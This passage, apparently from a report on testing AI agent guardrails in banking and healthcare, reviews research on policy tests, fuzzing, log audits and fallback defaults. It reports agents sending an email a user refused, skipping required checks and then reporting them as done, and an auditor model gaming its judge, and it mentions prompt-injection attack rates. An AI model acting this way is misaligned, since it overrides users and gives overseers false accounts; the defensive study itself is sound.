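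The test covers the whole working system, including the drug codes, the data feeds and the local settings. A practice that ran it on the records agent would find that R3 no longer recognises a drug's code, if staff chose the drug from the live list. But the testers wrote the fictional patient's record, so it is complete. If the test patient takes warfarin, the record lists it and R4 blocks the ibuprofen. The practice would pass this test, but R4 would still fail to block ibuprofen for a real patient whose warfarin appears only in the cardiologist's records.

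### Generating test cases for an agent

Writing scenarios by hand is slow. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, generate them in simulated workplaces, each with its own tools and a database that the software can reset. A rule like T1 would go through five steps:

1. The software fills in a template. "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]" becomes "Each transfer must not exceed $500", with a small program that checks the amount.
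2. A language model writes requests, some meant to make the agent break the rule and others meant to make it comply.
3. An agent that hasn't seen the rule responds to each request by proposing a tool call.
4. The software runs the call on a fresh copy of the database and records the result.
5. The checking program and a language model both judge the call. They judge what the agent did, which may differ from what the request intended. People then review the cases chosen for the final tests.

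The templates cover ten kinds of policy, including limits on amounts, access to one's own records, approval by two people, and backdating. Shang and colleagues used 698 simulated workplaces to produce training cases and another 254 for tests. In every test case that breaks a policy, the agent uses a permitted tool, so a guardrail that only lists forbidden tools would catch none of these violations.

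The researchers used the training cases to improve a guard, which in their system is a language model that reads the policy and judges each proposed call. These are the results on the larger of two test sets:

| System | Sessions in which a violation got through | Harmless sessions blocked or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the policy in its own instructions | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Separate guard, before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
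| Separate guard, after training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

Training more than halved the guard's missed cases but doubled its wrongful refusals. Shang and colleagues didn't compare their guard with a complete set of executable checks, so we can't tell from these figures how a rule engine would perform.

A bank that already has explicit rules could use the generated cases as tests, especially because they include actions that the guardrail should allow. T1 and T3 fit two of the ten kinds of policy. But none of the ten concerns drug interactions, and every violation has to be visible in a single call, which excludes the two $6,000 transfers. Someone also has to supply the policy. The method can show that a known rule fails in an unexpected situation, but it doesn't search for rules that nobody has thought of.

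### What a coverage figure measures

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to play a customer who adapts to the agent's replies, unlike a scripted test, which sends the same messages regardless. This auditor tested a flight-booking agent that had to follow 20 policies, such as asking for confirmation before changing a booking. The auditor had access only to the conversation, while the scoring software also used the agent's tool calls. Training rewarded the auditor more for exposing a new kind of violation than for repeating an old one, and penalized it for messages that no real customer would write.

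| Tester | Policies that the agent broke at least once in 50 conversations |
|---|---|
| Scripted conversations | 1 of 20 |
| Larger model playing the customer, without training | 7 of 20 |
| Trained auditor | 11 of 20 |
| Larger model playing a cooperative customer | 12 of 20 |

Training clearly helped, but the cooperative customer exposed violations of one more policy than the auditor did. Because this customer completed its bookings, it reached the point where a fare-disclosure policy applies, and the agent broke that policy. A bank might therefore learn as much from simulated customers who complete their transactions as from those who look for violations.

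The auditor rarely got the agent as far as a booking or cancellation. In one set of 50 conversations, the agent made 461 searches but only three bookings and no cancellations. In another conversation, the auditor kept asking for seats for eight passengers, but the agent never called the booking tool, so the test couldn't show whether it would follow the passenger limit. If the agent never broke a policy, that may only be because the test never reached it.

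Mishra and colleagues summarise such results as a coverage figure:

> Coverage = policies broken during the test ÷ policies on the list

The auditor's coverage is 11 ÷ 20, or 55%. The denominator includes only written policies, so if the airline forgot to write down a twenty-first, coverage would still be 55%, and even 100% coverage would not reveal the omission. Ordinary test coverage, the share of rules that have a test, has the same limitation. The bank can have tests for T1, T2 and T3 and report 100% coverage, yet have no test for a transfer from a frozen account.

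A count of violations can mislead in a different way. One version of the auditor exposed 1,914 violations per 100 conversations and another exposed only 836, but the second version exposed more kinds. Some of the violations were false. A language model judged four of the policies during training, and it agreed with two human annotators on only 40% of a sample of 208 cases. One auditor learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The number of missing confirmations the judge reported rose from 133 to 302 during training, but an exact check confirmed none of them.

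### Damaging a rule to test the tests

A rule may pass all its tests because it is right or because the tests are too weak to show that it is wrong. Mutation testing checks the tests. The programmer deliberately introduces an error into the rule and runs the tests again. If they still pass, they would also miss the same error made by accident.

Suppose the bank has three tests for T1. A $500 transfer without approval should go through, a $12,000 transfer without approval should not, and a $12,000 transfer with its own approval should. The programmer tries six changes:

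| Change to T1 | Do the three tests notice? | Extra test that would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the rule | Yes, $12,000 goes through without approval | |
| Raise the limit to $100,000 | Yes, for the same reason | |
| Ignore approvals | Yes, the approved $12,000 no longer goes through | |
| Replace "over $10,000" with "$10,000 or more" | No | Allow exactly $10,000 without approval |
| Raise the limit to $11,000 | No | Refuse $10,000.01 without approval |
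| Accept an approval for any other transfer | No | Refuse $12,000 when the only approval is for another payee |

The tests catch three of the six changes. Adding the three tests in the last column catches the rest.

Cedar's equivalence check can help find the missing tests. Comparing the original rule set with a damaged one might return a transfer of exactly $10,000, which the two treat differently. Someone then has to decide whether that transfer needs approval. This may raise a question about the requirement itself, since the manager who set the limit may have wanted approval for $10,000 too. If the solver finds no difference, no test of a single decision could distinguish the two versions. This can happen when another rule already forbids everything the damaged rule used to forbid.

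The programmer can also delete T1 and replay last year's requests. If none of the decisions change, perhaps no customer tried to send a large amount without approval, or perhaps T1 was reading the amount in the wrong unit.

Mutation only alters existing rules, so it can't find a missing one. The bank could catch all six changes to T1 and still have no rule about frozen accounts.

### Fuzzing with ordinary requests

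Fuzzing varies the input while keeping the rules fixed. Programmers have long fuzzed software by feeding it large numbers of unusual files to make it crash. *No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied fuzzing to agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent uses for a task such as running a smart home. Most of a skill's safety rules are prose that the agent is supposed to follow, so they are more like a written policy than a rule set.

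The software turns each safety rule into a forbidden pattern of events. For the rule "Deletes require user confirmation", the pattern is a request that leads to a deletion with no confirmation in between. A language model writes harmless requests, an agent carries them out in an isolated copy of the system, and the software measures how close each run came to the pattern. It then varies the requests whose runs came closest. The variations resemble the ways people talk, such as answering "My wife already said yes" when asked to confirm, asking the agent to "take care of" a file instead of to delete it, or requesting a payment of $99.99, just below a limit.

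Li and colleagues collected 13,433 skills from a public marketplace in March 2026 and selected 402 that had explicit safety rules and could change sensitive data or settings. In 120 of the 402 (30%), an ordinary request led the agent to break one of the skill's rules. The search averaged 11 minutes per skill. In a sample of 50 skills, the full method, which chooses its variations carefully, exposed violations in 17, compared with 8 for random rewordings.

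One smart-home skill requires the agent to ask before it unlocks a door. When a user wrote "Unlock the front door", the agent unlocked it at once, because the confirmation script reads its answer from a terminal. The agent had no terminal, and the script treated the missing answer as a yes. In another skill, a user refused to approve an email and the agent sent it anyway, on the grounds that the user had already supplied the text.

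Reading the rules would not have been enough to find these faults. Li and colleagues had a language model rate how clear and specific every safety rule was. In 46 of the 120 skills with violations (38%), it had rated all the rules as well written. Well-rated rules can therefore still be violated, but without the same figure for the other 282 skills, we can't tell whether they fail less often than others. Human reviewers might have been more critical, but they would also have struggled to tell from the text how a script behaves without a terminal.

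Many skills also lack rules for operations that are as sensitive as the ones they guard. One skill for managing remote computers requires confirmation before the agent adds a computer, but not before it removes one or changes who may open a file. The smart-home skill guards its on, off and toggle commands, but not a general "call" command that can operate the same lock. Whoever wrote the rule seems to have thought of the commands by name rather than of everything that could open the door.

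The bank could make the same mistake by attaching T1, T2 and T3 only to the transfer tool when the agent also has a general tool for sending commands to the payment system. Staff can find such a gap by starting from the payment system and listing every tool that can make it move money. Each of those tools needs the same rules, or the guardrail needs to check commands where they enter the payment system.

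The 30% warrants some caution. A language model labels the events in each run, and the software combines the events of three runs before looking for a violation. When Li and colleagues submitted the paper, maintainers or the marketplace had confirmed the faults in three of the 26 skills with previously unknown, security-relevant violations. The method also depends mainly on existing rules. It checks every skill for a few universal dangers, such as deleting data without confirmation, but it can't detect a breach of a special requirement that the skill's author never wrote down.

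### Right outcomes after skipped checks

Log audits check past sessions for problems, including sessions that ended well. Suppose an airline refunds any booking that a customer cancels within 24 hours. A customer says "I booked this morning", and the agent cancels the booking without looking up the date. If the customer told the truth, the result is correct and a test of the final outcome will pass, but the agent would have done the same for a customer who lied. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, call this a near miss because the agent followed the rule only by luck.

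The method goes through a session's log and, at each tool call that changes something, runs the program that checks the relevant rule and notes which facts the program looks up. If the agent had not already obtained one of those facts, from the same tool or an equivalent one, the call is a near miss. For the cancellation, the program looks up the booking date, but the log contains no earlier call that returned it.

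Rabinovich and colleagues tested six models on 50 airline tasks, with four attempts at each. Near misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the sessions in which the agent changed something, even though the final result was right. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, later made a similar count for an agent based on GPT-5.4. They counted individual changes instead of whole sessions, so their rates are not comparable with the earlier ones:

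| Changes made without a required lookup, in successful tasks | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| Agent with PolicyGuard, which checks each proposed change | 32.5% | 47.3% |
| Agent with PolicyGuide, which tracks the whole procedure | 15.6% | 34.7% |

PolicyGuide, the researchers' own system, keeps a map of the steps a policy requires and gives the agent the next one. It had the lowest rates, but about a third of the agent's changes in the shop still lacked a lookup.

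In a third set of tasks, for a telephone company, the near-miss rate was zero for all three systems. But these tasks mostly involve guiding customers through repairs on their own phones, and the near-miss count includes neither what customers say nor what they do to their phones. Kang and colleagues therefore had two team members write a separate list of the required steps and their order. The agent alone reached the right result in 79 of 160 attempts, but followed the procedure in only 28 of those. In the other 51, it skipped a required step or took the steps in the wrong order, and none of these attempts was counted as a near miss.

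Audits can also find rules that nobody was scoring. AgentPex, the tool presented in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the agent's logs against them. *Willful Disobedience* covers 424 sessions in which agents worked for a telephone company, a shop or an airline. The tool found that agents broke a standing rule in many of the sessions with a perfect benchmark score. For example, the agents had to use a calculator tool but sometimes did the arithmetic themselves. The benchmark scored only the final result, so it could not penalise this.

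Most of the violations were less serious. In 449 of the 723 that the tool counted, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbid. This happened in 128 of 140 sessions with Claude. Staff who read such a list from the top might give up before reaching a violation that could cost someone money, so they should sort the rules by the harm a breach could do.

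An audit should use the log of tool calls and their results rather than the agent's own summary. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work under long company manuals, the agents sometimes skipped a required check and then behaved as if it had succeeded. At other times, they carried out the check and acted against its result. Their final reports could be detailed but wrong, and the paper rates them as the least reliable part of the record.

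Even that log records only what the agent looked up, not whether it used the information. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on healthcare administration, measured what share of the relevant policies the agents opened. They had opened 66% on average in failures where they made something up, but only 18.5% in failures to comply with a policy. Telling an agent to read the policy might help with compliance failures, but it would help less when the agent had the text and contradicted it.

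Near misses matter less for facts that the guardrail checks itself. For example, T2 looks up the payee's status in the bank's database, whether or not the agent has. Near misses are more useful for finding rules that the bank lacks. Suppose the logs show that customers often say "my landlord has a new account number" and the agent changes the saved payee at once. No rule covers changes to saved payees, so the near-miss program has nothing to run, but a person who checks the source of each fact will notice that the new number came only from the customer. The bank can then add a rule that it must verify the payee again after any such change.

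### Sampling just below a limit

When a bank sets a threshold for suspicious payments, investigators review only the payments above it, so nobody sees any suspicious ones below it. To find out whether the threshold is too high, the bank can have investigators review a random sample of payments just below it as if the software had flagged them. Banks call this below-the-line testing. Part 504 of the New York Department of Financial Services' regulations requires banks to keep assessing whether their monitoring rules and thresholds are still relevant, and below-the-line testing supplies evidence for that assessment.

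Suppose a rule flags customers who pay in more than $10,000 within five days, and 2,000 customers a year pay in between $8,000 and $10,000. Investigators review a random 200 of them and find six suspicious cases:

> 6 ÷ 200 = 3%, and 3% of 2,000 = 60 customers

The bank is probably missing about 60 suspicious customers in this range, although with a sample of this size the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 130. It can compare this with the work of handling the 2,000 extra alerts a year that lowering the threshold to $8,000 would produce. Finding no cases in the sample of 200 would not have shown that the range is safe, because there could still be about 30 among the 2,000.

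Employees could use the same method for the payments agent's rule T1, reviewing some of the transfers between $8,000 and $10,000 that went through without approval. For R3, a pharmacist at the medical practice could review orders for doses just below the maximum. These reviews would test whether the limit is set at the right level, but not whether the rule is based on the right thing. The 400 mg ibuprofen order was dangerous because of the warfarin and might be far below the dose limit. A random sample of all allowed orders is more likely to include such a case, though most of the reviewed orders would be harmless.

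A sample also contains only what the monitoring system receives. At TD Bank, most of the monitoring never received domestic payments between banks, so no sample taken just below a threshold could have included them. To include them, the bank would have had to sample its full ledger of payments.

### Alarms on how often a rule fires

A count of how often each rule fires can reveal a rule that has stopped working, as at Starling Bank, where nobody was tracking the alerts. The difficulty is to decide how long a silence has to last before it means something. If a rule fires λ times a month on average, and the occasions are independent of each other, the probability that it stays silent for *t* months by chance is:

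> P(silence) = e^(−λ*t*)

This falls to 5% when λ*t* is about 3. The bank can therefore raise an alarm when a rule has been silent for three times its usual interval:

| How often the rule normally fires | Silence before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 30 times a month | 3 days |
| Once a month | 3 months |
| Once a year | 3 years |

With an alarm at 5%, a bank with hundreds of rules would get many false alarms, so it might wait longer before raising an alarm about less important rules. Waiting is useless either way for a rule that fires once a year. Staff should instead send a forbidden request through a test copy of the system every day, using codes and account details from the live lists, and check that the guardrail refuses it.

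A sudden rise in refusals can also reveal a stale rule. If T2 normally refuses ten payments a day and one morning refuses 900, the wording in the payee database has probably changed, and the bank can correct the rule before most customers notice.

A change of drug codes is hard to detect from refusals, so the practice could also count the orders for which R3 finds no maximum dose. If the pharmacy changes the codes of 50 common drugs, this count rises the same day, even if nobody orders an overdose for months. Similarly, the bank can monitor the typical transfer amount that T1 receives, which would immediately fall to a hundredth of its former value if the unit changed from cents to dollars.

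### Facts that the log never recorded

A rule that reads only the family practice's records can't distinguish a patient who gets warfarin from another clinic from one who takes none. The practice's log has the same limit:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Ibuprofen, 400 mg | Ibuprofen, 400 mg |
| Other medicines on record | None | None |
| Result of R4 | No interaction found | No interaction found |
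| Decision | Allowed | Allowed |
| *Not in the log: medicines from other clinics* | *None* | *Warfarin* |

No analysis of the first four rows can tell the patients apart, no matter how many years of logs the practice keeps. The order for patient B is not a near miss, because the agent looked up the list of medicines as it should. A pharmacist who reviews the order using only the practice's records will approve it too.

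The gap is harder to notice because software often treats a missing fact as false. FORGE, the guardrail of Palumbo and colleagues, treats a fact as false if it can't derive it from its records and rules. If nobody supplies the bank's list of court orders, no account counts as frozen. A rule that forbids transfers from frozen accounts would then block none of those transfers, and the log would show that the guardrail had applied the rule each time.

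To find such a field, the practice needs information from outside its own system. It could phone a random sample of patients and ask what they take, including medicines from other doctors and from shops. It could also check what happened to patients after the agent's orders. If patient B goes to hospital with internal bleeding, the hospital's letter will probably mention the warfarin. Someone at the practice can then compare the letter with the log, see that the list of medicines was empty, and ask for a feed of prescriptions from other clinics. The bank can do the same with complaints, fraud reports and letters from courts. For each one, staff can ask which fact would have changed the decision and whether the guardrail could have had access to it.

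## What the guardrail does when no rule applies

Tests, log audits and letters from hospitals reveal some missing rules, but a request that no rule covers can still arrive before anyone has noticed the gap. The guardrail then applies its default, which can be to allow the action, refuse it, escalate it to a person, or pass it to a language model that decides from the written policy. No default would have stopped the ibuprofen order, because a rule permitted it.

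### Four defaults for two requests

The first request is to pay a $3,000 deposit to a new landlord, one of the transfers that rules A to D left undecided. In the second, a patient has collapsed at night on a hospital's surgical ward, and an intensive-care doctor who has never treated the patient asks the records agent for the patient's medicines and allergies. The hospital's policy has no rule permitting this request, because its emergency exception covers only the emergency department.

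| Default | Error that a gap causes | The landlord's deposit | The doctor's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Missed cases | If the "landlord" is a fraudster, the customer or the bank loses $3,000 | The doctor gets the record at once, but so would a nosy employee, at the expense of the patient's privacy |
| Deny | Wrongful refusals | The customer may lose the flat | The patient may receive a drug that they are allergic to |
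| Escalate | Delay, and the reviewer's mistakes | The bank pays an employee to check, and the customer waits | The patient waits while someone finds a person with authority |
| Pass to a model | Both missed cases and wrongful refusals | The customer or the bank pays for a missed fraud, and the customer for a wrong refusal | The patient suffers from either error |

The organisation chooses the default, but the harm often falls on others. A bank that refuses every undecided transfer avoids fraud losses and reviewers' wages, but a customer whose deposit is blocked may lose a flat. The bank may therefore prefer refusal even where escalation would be better for the bank and its customers taken together.

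Developers can also choose a default without noticing. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) describes a prototype that applies policies to agents' plans. The prototype agreed with all 42 published verdicts that Chernov could encode from a library of rules for rejecting unsafe software configurations. Example policies from Cedar, a language for writing access policies, then exposed the prototype's hidden assumption that anything no rule rejects is allowed. Cedar denies anything no rule permits, so the assumption would have inverted every access policy.

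### Refusal by default in LeanGuard

LeanGuard, the guardrail that Sankar and colleagues wrote in Lean, refuses an action unless it has positive grounds to allow it. Besides permits and forbids, its policies contain requirements, which are conditions that must hold whenever they apply. The full test is:

> allow the call ⇔ at least one permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no applicable forbid holds, and no relevant rule fails with an error

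The payments agent could have one permit that covers customers' transfers, with T1, T2 and T3 as requirements. A transfer that satisfies the permit but not T2 would fail, as it would in Cedar.

LeanGuard differs from Cedar on the last condition, because Cedar ignores a rule that fails with an error. Suppose a rule permits transfers from accounts that are *not* on the list of frozen accounts, and the list doesn't load. A guardrail that treats missing facts as false, like FORGE, would allow every transfer. LeanGuard distinguishes "false" from "unknown" and refuses the transfers until the list loads. It would also refuse a paracetamol order for a patient with no recorded weight if the dose limit depends on weight.

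Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models on two benchmarks. τ²-Bench has 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. DTap combines harmless tasks with direct attacks, in which the user asks for something harmful, and indirect attacks, in which the harmful instruction is hidden in material the agent reads.

| | No guardrail | LeanGuard, refusal only | LeanGuard, refusal with the reason |
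|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| DTap: harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | Not tested | 12.5% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | Not tested | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | Not tested | 3.8% |

On τ²-Bench, task completion fell by 1.8 points when LeanGuard gave its reasons and by 3.8 points when it gave none. Chance could explain the smaller drop, but probably not the larger one. The loss came from the retail tasks, where completion fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with reasons. Results on the airline and telecom tasks rose slightly. One retail rule was stricter than the benchmark's own policy and blocked 158 calls, which may account for part of the loss.

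Refusing by default did little harm in this test. LeanGuard refused 534 calls, about a third of its policy refusals, because no permit covered the tool. Nearly all of these calls came from telephone-company agents that tried to operate the customer's phone themselves. Refusing them was correct because the agents had to use one of their own tools instead.

DTap's fall from 53.1% to 12.5% needs more care. In this test, LeanGuard required a separate authorisation for each effect of a call, such as reading a record or placing a trade. The researchers gave the session authority to read the customer's own records and public data, and no authority to write anything. A harmless request to book a flight, buy shares or send an email therefore had to fail. Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,918 harmless cases that agents completed only without the guardrail by LeanGuard's first intervention:

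| First intervention | Cases |
|---|---|
| It refused to register the patient, so later medical steps had no patient to work on | 992 |
| It refused another write that had no authority or approval | 810 |
| It could not establish a fact or the effect of a call | 103 |
| None; the two runs differed by chance | 13 |

The first two rows make up 94% of the loss. Only about 5% began with missing evidence, such as an order for shares at the market price, whose cost nobody knows in advance. The true share could be higher, because a trade that failed for lack of authority might also have failed the evidence check. But most of the 40-point drop reflects the agent's read-only access rather than how often LeanGuard misjudges a request that the session has authority to make.

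The telephone company's harmless tasks rarely require a write, and agents completed 75.3% of them with LeanGuard, compared with 75.1% without it. Successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In travel and finance, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to zero. Successful direct attacks also fell to zero there, but the read-only setting prevents an agent from making any payment, including one an attacker requests. Sankar and colleagues accept that this setting overstates the protection. A payments agent must be able to make payments, and the test doesn't show how many harmful transfers would get through once it can.

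A refusal does less harm if the agent learns what was missing. After a bare refusal on τ²-Bench, agents repeated the same call and failed again 30% of the time, compared with 22% when they received the reason. With the reason, they later met the missing condition and completed 9.1% of refused actions, compared with 5.5% without it. The researchers also used Lean to search for a small change to a refused call and prove that the policy allows the changed call. It found one for 88 of 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, mostly by sending a refund to the original payment method. They ran this search after the experiment, so no agent used the results. It also wouldn't help the new tenant, because a payment to someone else wouldn't pay the landlord.

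### Stricter rules and unfinished work

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, measured the cost of strictness by replaying recorded sequences of software-development actions, such as editing files and running commands. They inserted unsafe calls and faults, and applied five sets of rules, each stricter than the last:

| Rule set | Unsafe calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Tasks completed |
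|---|---|---|---|
| P0: no rules | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| P1: checks on the form of the call | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| P2: lists of allowed and forbidden tools | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| P3: limits on arguments and on the number of calls | 59.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| P4: approval for risky calls, and removal of secrets from output | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

P1 and P2 blocked none of the unsafe calls. P3 was the first to block any, and also the first to block calls wrongly. Even a low rate of wrongly blocked calls can stop a lot of work, because one refusal may end a task with many steps.

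The size of the drop probably doesn't carry over to a live agent, which can try a permitted route after a refusal. The study is also small, with 225 runs, 45 for each rule set. The difference in completed tasks between P3 and P4 is about three runs, which chance could explain. Sigdel and Baral also simulated the approvals.

### A language model as the fallback

A model could read the bank's manual and decide about the landlord's deposit in seconds. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) tested how well models apply a policy they receive with the case. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The model has to list every rule the conversation breaks. At the first level, it can judge each rule separately. The second level adds exceptions and conditions that change how other rules apply, and the third rewrites everything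 in invented terms that the model has to learn from the policy.

| Share of cases with exactly the right list | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a model built to apply custom policies | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

These scores understate how well the models would work as a fallback. A typical case breaks about six rules, and a model that finds only five of them scores zero. A guardrail only has to decide correctly whether to allow or refuse. Newer models may also do better.

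When a policy included exceptions, models often applied one because a phrase resembled its condition, and overlooked context that ruled it out. This is a serious weakness when handling the surgical ward's request, because a model that relaxes the rules whenever it reads "emergency" would help the intensive-care doctor but would also relax them for any employee who types the word.

SafePyramid provides little evidence about cases that no rule settles. Each of its cases has an official answer, and human reviewers removed any they found ambiguous in the samples they checked. It also tests conversations, not tool calls. A model could apply existing rules well and still guess when no rule applies, as GPT-5 usually did in the earlier test on hospital incident reports. GPT-5.5 did much better, so a bank would have to measure how the model it uses handles such cases.

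### Escalation and the reviewer's workload

Escalating to a person is attractive when no rule applies, because a person can telephone the landlord or ask the doctor a question, but it takes up limited staff time. Suppose a bank's agent handles 50,000 transfers a day, 2% of them match no rule, and an employee needs three minutes for each of those. The 1,000 cases take 50 hours of work every day, at least until the bank writes rules for the common ones.

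Hospitals have long used software that interrupts people for a decision. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers at an Alabama hospital received in 2023. The prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those about potentially life-threatening reactions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a median override rate of 87% for drug interaction alerts elsewhere.

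Many of those overrides were probably right. Only 9.7% of the Alabama alerts were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs. For 52% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug after staff recorded the allergy, and presumably tolerated it. So the override rate alone can't show that doctors were careless. However, doctors at the hospital told the researchers that they expect false alarms and pick a meaningless reason to get past them, a habit that will also get them past the rare alert that matters.

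In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 81% of the doctors surveyed felt overwhelmed by alerts and 55% admitted dismissing them unread. The researchers then removed two types of alert, which together made up about 13,000 alerts a month, and found no significant change in prescribing.

Doctors respond differently to a narrower alert, though their response still varies by specialty. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Doctors overrode it in 882 of 2,361 cases (37%). The override rate was 4% in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine.

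An alert usually goes to the doctor who wants to place the order, while an escalated transfer goes to an employee with no stake in it, so the bank's reviewers might read more carefully. But if 98 of every 100 deposits they see are harmless, they too will learn to expect a harmless one. The bank can check whether they are paying attention by mixing in test cases they should refuse.

### Access first, review afterwards

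The intensive-care doctor can't wait for a reviewer. Many hospitals handle such cases with "break-the-glass" access. As *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes it, a clinician overrides the normal controls in an emergency and must give a reason, the system logs the access, and someone reviews it later.

The review step tends to fail. Australia's national health record system has an emergency function that opens records patients have restricted. By law, a clinician may use it if they reasonably believe access is necessary to reduce a serious threat to someone and getting the patient's consent is unreasonable or impracticable. A serious threat to public health also qualifies. For OAIC's *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*, the privacy regulator surveyed clinics and pharmacies that national logs showed had used the function in 2022.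 Of those that replied, 65% said they had not used it. Only 28% recorded each use, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. The regulator found little evidence of unlawful access, but with so few reviews, misuse could easily have gone unnoticed.

Staff can also start using an emergency route routinely. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of all users had authorised themselves to open patient records, reaching about half of 100,000 records this way. With that many uses, a reviewer can't easily spot misuse, such as an employee looking up a neighbour.

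For the records agent, the doctor should declare the emergency through their own login, because an agent that could declare one itself could get around every refusal. Emergency access should cover reading one patient's record for a few hours, and a named person should review each use the next day. If emergency access becomes common on a ward, the permits there are probably too narrow.

### Comparing expected costs

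The best default depends on how often undecided requests are harmful and on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the share of undecided requests that the requirement forbids. Let *H* be the harm from allowing one of those, *W* the cost of refusing a legitimate request, *D* the cost of delaying a legitimate request for review, and *c* the cost of the review itself. Suppose reviewers approve 10% of forbidden requests and never refuse a legitimate one. A model approves 30% of forbidden requests, refuses 10% of legitimate ones, and costs almost nothing to run. The expected cost per request is then:

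> Allow: *pH*
>
> Deny: (1 − *p*)*W*
>
> Escalate: *c* + (1 − *p*)*D* + 0.1*pH*
>
> Model: 0.3*pH* + 0.1(1 − *p*)*W*

The next table uses *p* = 2% and *c* = $5. All the figures are invented, including the dollar values for harm to patients. The lowest cost in each row is in bold.

| Undecided request | *H* | *W* | *D* | Allow | Deny | Escalate | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a new plumber $80 | $80 | $20 | $1 | **$1.60** | $19.60 | $6.14 | $2.44 |
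| Pay a new shop $300 | $300 | $20 | $1 | $6.00 | $19.60 | $6.58 | **$3.76** |
| Pay a new landlord $3,000 | $3,000 | $20 | $1 | $60.00 | $19.60 | **$11.98** | $19.96 |
| Permanently delete a patient's old scans | $50,000 | $1 | $0 | $1,000.00 | **$0.98** | $105.00 | $300.10 |
| Open a record in an emergency | $1,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | **$20.00** | $19,600.00 | $4,907.00 | $1,966.00 |

Each of the four defaults is cheapest in at least one row, so using a single default for the whole system would be expensive in some cases. Refusal is best for the scans because nobody can restore them once they're deleted, and nothing is lost by keeping them. In the emergency, even a short delay costs more than the occasional breach of privacy. That breach is irreversible too, so reversibility alone doesn't determine which default is best. Reviewing each emergency access afterwards adds $5, which pays for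 itself if it reduces improper access from 2% of requests to 1.5%.

The best default for an action depends on how easy the action is to undo. If the bank could recover nine out of ten fraudulent $3,000 deposits, for example by holding the money for a day, the average harm would fall to $300. If we ignore the cost of the hold, the landlord's deposit would have the same costs as the $300 payment, so a model would be the cheapest fallback.

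The results also depend on the error rates. If tired reviewers approved half the fraudulent deposits instead of a tenth, escalating the $3,000 payment would cost $35.98, more than refusing it or passing it to a model. The default can also change *p*, because fraudsters who learn that the bank allows undecided payments of $80 will send more of them. With these figures, allowing such payments is no longer the cheapest choice once about 3.4% of them are fraudulent. The bank can watch for an increase in fraud by investigating a random sample of the payments its default allowed.

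## Changing the rules without breaking correct decisions

A default only limits the damage from a missing rule, so the bank should change the rules once it knows about a gap. But any change can cause regressions, which are decisions that were right before the change and wrong after it. In the case of the two $6,000 transfers, the obvious fix also delays payments that the bank has no reason to stop.

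### Adding a daily total to T1

The bank first has to find out what failed. The log shows that T1 received the right amounts and applied the $10,000 limit correctly, so neither the data nor the code is at fault. The bank's manual has the same limit as T1 and also omits a daily total. The policy itself is therefore missing a requirement, so the bank has to correct the manual as well as the rule. Otherwise, someone who later compares the two may find that the rule has no source in the manual and delete it.

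A programmer shouldn't decide what the missing requirement is. A daily limit could cover one account or all of a customer's accounts, and each choice delays different payments. Suppose the head of fraud prevention decides that a customer who sends other people more than $10,000 in 24 hours needs an employee's approval. Staff can then apply the same rule to all such transfers. In the airline benchmark, by contrast, fixing one task at a time produced contradictory results.

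The programmer starts by adding T4, the 24-hour limit on an account's unapproved transfers, as a second forbid rule alongside T1. Adding a forbid rule can't permit anything new, which a solver can confirm, so every changed decision goes from "allow" to "needs approval". Reviewers can concentrate on legitimate payments that the new rule would delay.

Next, the bank applies the old and new rules to last month's requests, and the head of fraud prevention reviews the decisions that differ. These examples are invented, and the first draft leaves two of the five decisions unchanged:

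| Proposed transfer | Earlier that day, without approval | T1 alone | First draft | Second draft | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 to a builder | $6,000 to the same builder | Allow | Approval | Approval | Approval |
| $12,000 to a car dealer | Nothing | Approval | Approval | Approval | Approval |
| $3,000 in rent | $8,000 to the customer's own savings account | Allow | Approval | Allow | Allow |
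| $6,000 to a landlord's new account | $6,000 to the landlord's old account, which came back because the account no longer exists | Allow | Approval | Allow | Allow |
| $7,000 from a savings account | $7,000 from the same customer's current account | Allow | Allow | Approval | Approval |

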